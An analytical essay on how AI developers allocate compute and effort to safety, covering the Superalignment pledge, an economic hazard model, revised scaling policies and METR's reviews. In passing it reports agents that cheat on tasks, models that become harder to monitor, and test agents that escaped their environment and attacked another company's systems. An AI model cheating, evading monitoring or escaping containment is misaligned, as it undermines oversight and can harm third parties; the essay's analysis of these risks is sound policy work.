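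A model that does whatever it is told will help a burglar pick a lock as readily as it helps a locksmith, so developers also train models to refuse some requests. This training is easier to call safety than training in obedience, since few customers would pay extra for it.

A company's safety share can change a great deal depending on whether it counts work that makes models both safer and more useful. If 6% of its R&D compute went to work that only makes models safer, 14% to training that does both, and 80% to everything else, it could report a safety share of 6% or 20% without doing anything differently. An airline has the same choice when it buys the more efficient and more reliable equipment that ICAO describes.

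Anthropic's decision to leave out such mixed work matches what some advocates of slowing AI recommend. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count compute as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) concedes that the boundary is fuzzy and prefers to err in the same direction. If a government limited capabilities work, companies would have a reason to relabel it as safety. Wrongly counting a harmless project as capabilities work would do little damage, but wrongly counting capabilities work as safety would let companies get around the limit.

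This rule makes sense for slowing AI down, but the figure it produces is too low for judging how well a company protects people, because it leaves out the mixed work.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that catch misuse, and the rest for customers or not at all. Even if all of the other R&D is safety research, the safety share depends on the total and on what counts:

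| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Other R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% |

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report such figures regularly and have independent auditors check them. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not class as capabilities work. Readers could then judge whether the labels were fair. This would be much better than one company's figure for one week.

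### A fifth and a third

In July 2023 OpenAI made probably the best-known promise to set aside a share of resources for safety. It pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 to safety, and the pledge did not cover compute it acquired later. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, it could have kept the pledge while the share going to safety fell to 10% in 2024 and 1.25% by 2027.

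In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A small allocation in the first year did not strictly break the four-year pledge, since OpenAI could have planned to make up the difference later. But OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, which left outsiders with no single team whose compute they could compare with the pledge.

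In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites both the pledge and a more ambitious 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D budgets. Those budgets include salaries as well as compute, and ethical use covers more than preventing accidents, so Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable. Even so, a third of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 would have cost about $1.4 billion, compared with $250 million at 6%.

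Round numbers like a fifth and a third are easy to remember and fairly easy to check, but they cannot show where further safety spending stops being worthwhile, because that depends on what the money would buy.

### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the benefits of more safety compute and where that compute should come from. A hypothetical developer divides its compute among *capability research*, which makes models more powerful, safety research, and serving customers. The baseline shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, so safety gets 9% of R&D compute, more than Anthropic reported.

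The model starts when AI can take over programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. Some of the danger comes from each month that a powerful model is in use, and the rest from each step to a more powerful one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

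monthly hazard rate = (danger from use + danger from progress) × e^(−*S*)

The speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

where *s* is the safety share of all compute. The first half stands for what the developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models that customers already use. The other half grows more and more slowly as the safety share rises, so tripling the share speeds up learning by only 37%. Because knowledge accumulates, though, the extra learning lowers the hazard rate by 43% by the end of the 18 months.

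The developer can take the extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, every advance arrives on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but leaves people exposed for longer to the models already in use. Customers also get better models later and wait longer for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished.

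Halving capability research's share delays the finish by only about four months, because Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute and that the developer's total compute doubles every six months.

Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The better choice depends on how much compute customers would get once capability research is finished. If they would get more than 63.5% of all compute, finishing early is valuable to them, and taking the extra safety compute from customers loses them less service for the same reduction in danger. If they would get less, a delay loses them little service, and capability research should give up some compute as well.

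That threshold depends on the other assumptions. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of all compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan estimates that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending, which leaves at least 62–73% for everything else. Gan uses the 73% figure to conclude that capability research would be the cheaper source at Anthropic. The 62% figure falls just short of the cut-off, and either figure includes some spending on things other than capability research.

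In the main case, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If they give up the same share of compute throughout, the division changes as follows:

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 23% |

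Using more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early protects for longer. This timing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Of the plans Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that wants to slow AI development and that also published Lifland's proposal. With a starting figure of 25%, the same approach lowers the chance of catastrophe to 14%. In both cases the extra safety compute removes about half of the danger that builds up over the period, so "about half" summarizes the result better than "24 percentage points".

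The halving also depends partly on an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. If a year of safety research would achieve much less than that, the extra compute would also achieve much less, so a reader who doubts that safety research works has no reason to be persuaded by the 51%.

### What would show underspending

A low safety share does not prove that a developer spends too little. At the imaginary plant, the same $2 million reserve would be 10% of a $20 million budget or 1% of a $200 million budget. To show that a developer spends too little, someone would have to identify unfunded protective work that would be worth more than it costs.

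Devoting one more percentage point of Anthropic's R&D compute to safety would have cost about $41 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. If a catastrophe would cost an illustrative $1 trillion, the extra point would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability by about 1 in 24,000. The required reduction is small, which helps explain why people who expect such catastrophes want a much larger share of compute to go to safety. But nobody can measure whether an extra point would lower the probability by that much.

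Developers could answer smaller questions with records they already have or could easily keep. If safety researchers wait days for chips while other teams do not, more compute would probably help. If the safety researchers leave chips idle, the company should hire more of them. The reports that OpenAI's leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips are therefore more useful than a percentage. They would be stronger evidence if readers also knew which experiments the team wanted to run and what OpenAI did with the chips.

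A company could also double the compute for some randomly chosen safety projects and ask outside researchers to compare their results with those of the other projects. If the extra compute produced little, the company would have a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on other safety work.

Monitoring is even easier to test. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems review its AI agents' actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts ranked just below those 50. If they often found serious problems, Anthropic would need more reviewers and could estimate how many.

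## How the asymmetry works inside AI developers

AI developers can measure how well some of their protections work far better than a plant owner can measure a standby cooling system. A safety team can run the same test a thousand times in an afternoon, while a plant's accident record takes years to build up. Reason's explanation for why production wins should therefore fit some of these companies' safety work well and some of it badly.

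### What a safety team can show

Information about production still arrives first. Within days of a release, a developer knows how many people are using the new model and what they are paying for it. It has the model's benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) even earlier. Managers can also count what engineers produce. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward people for lines of code. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the same restraint when a measure captures only part of the job.

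Safety teams can get numbers quickly too. Suppose testers give two AI agents the same tasks and count how often each cheats. One cheats in 0.5% of runs and the other in 2%, the same as the plant's hazard rates with and without its reserve.

Telling the agents apart takes about 900 runs of each, whereas telling the plants apart took about 900 years of operation in each group. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so careful testers would want more than 900, but they could still finish within days. A sales team can also use a measured cheating rate, since no customer wants an agent that cheats to handle its accounts. If one company makes both agents, its directors can see that one cheats a quarter as often as the other, which makes it hard to dismiss the cheating as unavoidable.

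These counts share a weakness with the injury statistics that BP's executives relied on before Texas City. They track frequent failures, and a model that almost never cheats on its tasks could still help somebody make a weapon. A count may also be low only because the developer trained the model to do well on the known scenarios, or because the testers missed some of the cheating. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that AI is getting harder to monitor and that models reveal less about how they reach their answers.

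Feedback on the most serious risks is as slow and unclear as Reason would expect. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish, whereas the imaginary plant would still be the same after a two-year study.

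Outside experts may also disagree with a developer about what its evidence shows. In May, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated AI research and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

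Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is much less useful as a warning if experts who have seen the private data can't tell whether models have crossed it.

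### Warnings about models that did no harm

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible news story, because it feared people would misuse it. Nine months later the company released it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Since then, sceptics have had many chances to argue that developers' warnings and precautions must have been excessive, because the models were released and no catastrophe followed.

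The sceptics have a point about the older models. Anthropic's chief executive agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023. Models at that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers.

But a model that cannot break into a computer network provides no evidence about the danger of one that can. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe. Even if all ten had been equally dangerous, the record would rule out only catastrophe rates above 26% per release. If only the newest model could have caused a catastrophe, the record contains a single trial and rules out only rates above 95%.

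Some of the safety record also comes from models that had safeguards running. Anthropic has used stricter safeguards on the relevant models since May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. If nobody has used those models to make a biological weapon, that is evidence about how safe they are with the classifiers on.

OpenAI responds to worries like these with "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps, learning from how people use each one, and making the next one safer. This argument works well for common harms. After ten million conversations without a particular kind of failure, a developer can be fairly confident that it happens less than about once in three million, provided that somebody would have noticed one. Small steps also make it more likely that a new danger first shows up in a mild form. Amodei makes a related argument when he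 calls today's models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong.

But most of this evidence comes from failures. Gradual release gives developers a reason to collect and study near misses, which is different from treating an empty accident log as proof of safety.

The industry had a serious near miss in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents (just as ready to do things nobody had asked for) could have caused a catastrophe. In Dillon's terms, Amodei wants developers to see the incident as a vulnerable near miss rather than a resilient one. He adds that less severe incidents of the same kind have happened at other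 companies, including his own.

The agents escaped during a test, so developers can get some evidence of this kind without releasing a model. Learning from releases also takes time. If a developer improves its models in small steps but takes one every few weeks, the next step comes too soon for a laboratory trial to inform it.

### Pledges that companies revised

In September 2023 Anthropic set itself a fixed rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, like the one airlines have for reserve fuel. If a model reached certain capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with making biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause.

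On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, which left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now put competitiveness and growth first.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

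Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Reason's point about feedback accounts for the ambiguous thresholds but not for competition, which would be a problem even for a company that knew the risks exactly. Say two equally advanced developers each add one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If both pause, they remove two points. If only one pauses, it bears all the losses from its pause but removes only one point, or less if its customers move to the rival and the rival grows. So a pause may be worthwhile for the two companies together but not for either one separately.

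Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the strictest safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It says it chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's intent. This is to its credit, since a quiet redefinition is harder to catch than an announced change. But the episode also shows that a rule is weak when the organization it binds can rewrite it. An airline can't cut its required 45 minutes of reserve fuel just because a competitor has started flying with less.

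The new policy does offer better feedback. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, must have outside experts review it in certain circumstances, and publicly grades itself against goals it does not treat as binding. Outsiders can learn something from the reports about how close the company thinks an emergency is, whereas the old pledge covered what it would do in one. METR's criticism suggests that outsiders can use the reports.

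The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in 2026 up to 8 July, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. The dates alone do not show whether the company loosened or tightened the policy. Comparing the latest version with the one from 2023 is a better check for drift than comparing each version with the one before it, because each change may look small on its own.

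It is less clear what OpenAI decided. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not disbanded the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

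OpenAI's reorganization came weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that the company described it as streamlining before a planned public offering. The timing doesn't establish a motive, because OpenAI could have been planning the change for months, and nobody has published evidence either way.

Constantin also worried that no single team now had the whole picture. Rasmussen described the same danger, in which each department assumes that the other layers of protection are as strong as ever. A single head of safety could prevent this, if that person has the time and staff to check those layers. Splitting up the work could even help, because a biologist who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner. Neither account gives the number of people or chips before and after the change, so the case does not show that OpenAI cut protection.

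Other developers besides Anthropic have weakened their pledges. In July the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI, published grades for nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the seven outside reviewers described a retreat they called "moving the goalposts". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

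Anthropic still received the best grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades covered 37 indicators and relied largely on public documents. Only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, and several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls.

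The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. When four rivals weaken similar promises, a shared cause seems likely. Competition is an obvious candidate, but the thresholds may also have been unworkable for all of them. Either way, a weaker pledge does not prove that a company spends less on safety.

### The calls to slow down

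Reason expected managers to turn towards safety after a bad scare, and in 2026 some did. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

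On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of agents might do. He argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough because safety work also needed time to catch up.

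His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on rivals and governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, another competitor, also endorsed the call.

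The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power at Anthropic. A slowdown could help a company that is already ahead. Amodei could be sincerely alarmed and also stand to gain, and readers can't tell from his essay which motive mattered more.

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is an interested party, but the company could support his claim by publishing how much revenue each decision cost. Amodei also reports that the outside evaluators have started work. His second essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit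 how fast companies can let AI improve itself.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. This was the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Between August and October, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

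The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an overall range of about 1.3 to 3, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

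Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside the September appeals. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic but does not prove bad faith. Most of the acceleration came before Amodei's essay, which cited faster progress as a reason to slow down, and he had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. METR's finding supports his description of the problem, but it also shows that Anthropic had kept accelerating up to the autumn even though he was worried about speed.

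If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety research has to move twice as fast to keep up. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of safety research with compute alone would require a developer to raise safety's share of all compute from 5% to 45%. That supports Amodei's view that more spending is not enough. However, AI can help safety researchers too. In Anthropic's July count, safety's share of the compute used for AI-run research was about twice its share of all R&D compute.

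METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, and it creates a conflict that a refinery rarely has. A refinery can publish its failed valve tests without helping its competitors make petrol, but the best evidence about how fast AI is advancing may also help a rival advance.

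Other developers may soon let evaluators in too. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps like Anthropic's across the industry. It will take time to learn whether evaluators elsewhere can publish the kind of evidence METR could not, and whether any company delays a model because of what evaluators find.

Reason's claim is consistent with a burst of concern in the months after a scare. A better test is whether evaluators still have their access and safety teams still have their staff after a successful share sale and two years without another scare.

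### Chips, customers and outsiders

Chips limit safety work at the leading AI developers more than money does. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, Mills reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. But when a safety team asks for a thousand chips for a month, it is asking for chips the company could otherwise use to train a new model or serve paying customers.

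Studies of company finances suggest that it matters whether a firm is short of cash or, like a metal mine in a price boom, earning unusually high returns on production. An AI developer in 2026 is more like the mine, since the return on each hour of computing has probably never been higher. Safety work that mostly needs people should be less affected, because developers have the cash to pay salaries. Time before a release is a separate constraint that neither cash nor chips can remove.

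However, safety work at an AI developer often improves the product. For example, training an agent not to cheat makes it easier to sell. The closest earlier case is the nuclear plants that utilities sold, where good maintenance also protected output.

Safety can also attract staff. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate it. His evidence is his own hiring experience, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. The effect also has to work against the competition that Anthropic blamed in February for its decision to drop its pledge.

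Customers and recruits are unlikely to reward all safety work equally. A customer notices when an agent deletes the wrong file, but will probably never notice that the developer has protected its models against theft by a foreign intelligence service, and may notice a classifier for biological weapons only when it blocks a harmless question about yeast. Anthropic found that it could provide its current safeguards at a reasonable cost, but doubts that it can do the same for the next ones. The market therefore gives the least support to safety work that, like the plant's reserve, is expensive, invisible and useful only in a disaster.

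The worst losses would fall mostly on people outside the company. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a group of rogue agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer worth $2 trillion could in theory pay for $300 billion in damage, whereas most owners of hazardous plants could not pay for their own worst accident. Mills reports that Trump and others cite civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe, and it might work for losses of this size. In practice, though, the victims would have to prove who was responsible, and the company's shares would fall just when it needed to sell them.

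Liability is much less effective at preventing larger losses. If a catastrophe cost $20 trillion, the owners of the same company could lose at most a tenth of that. A safeguard against it would save them money only if it prevented more than $10 of expected damage for every dollar it cost. Executives have some personal reason to be more careful, because the catastrophe would harm them and their families too. But each of them would bear a tiny part of the harm, and one who expects a rival to build the same model anyway may see little point in holding back. A regulator could make the imaginary plant's owner insure against the full loss, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that reached everybody, so the only remaining option is to require the safeguard by law.
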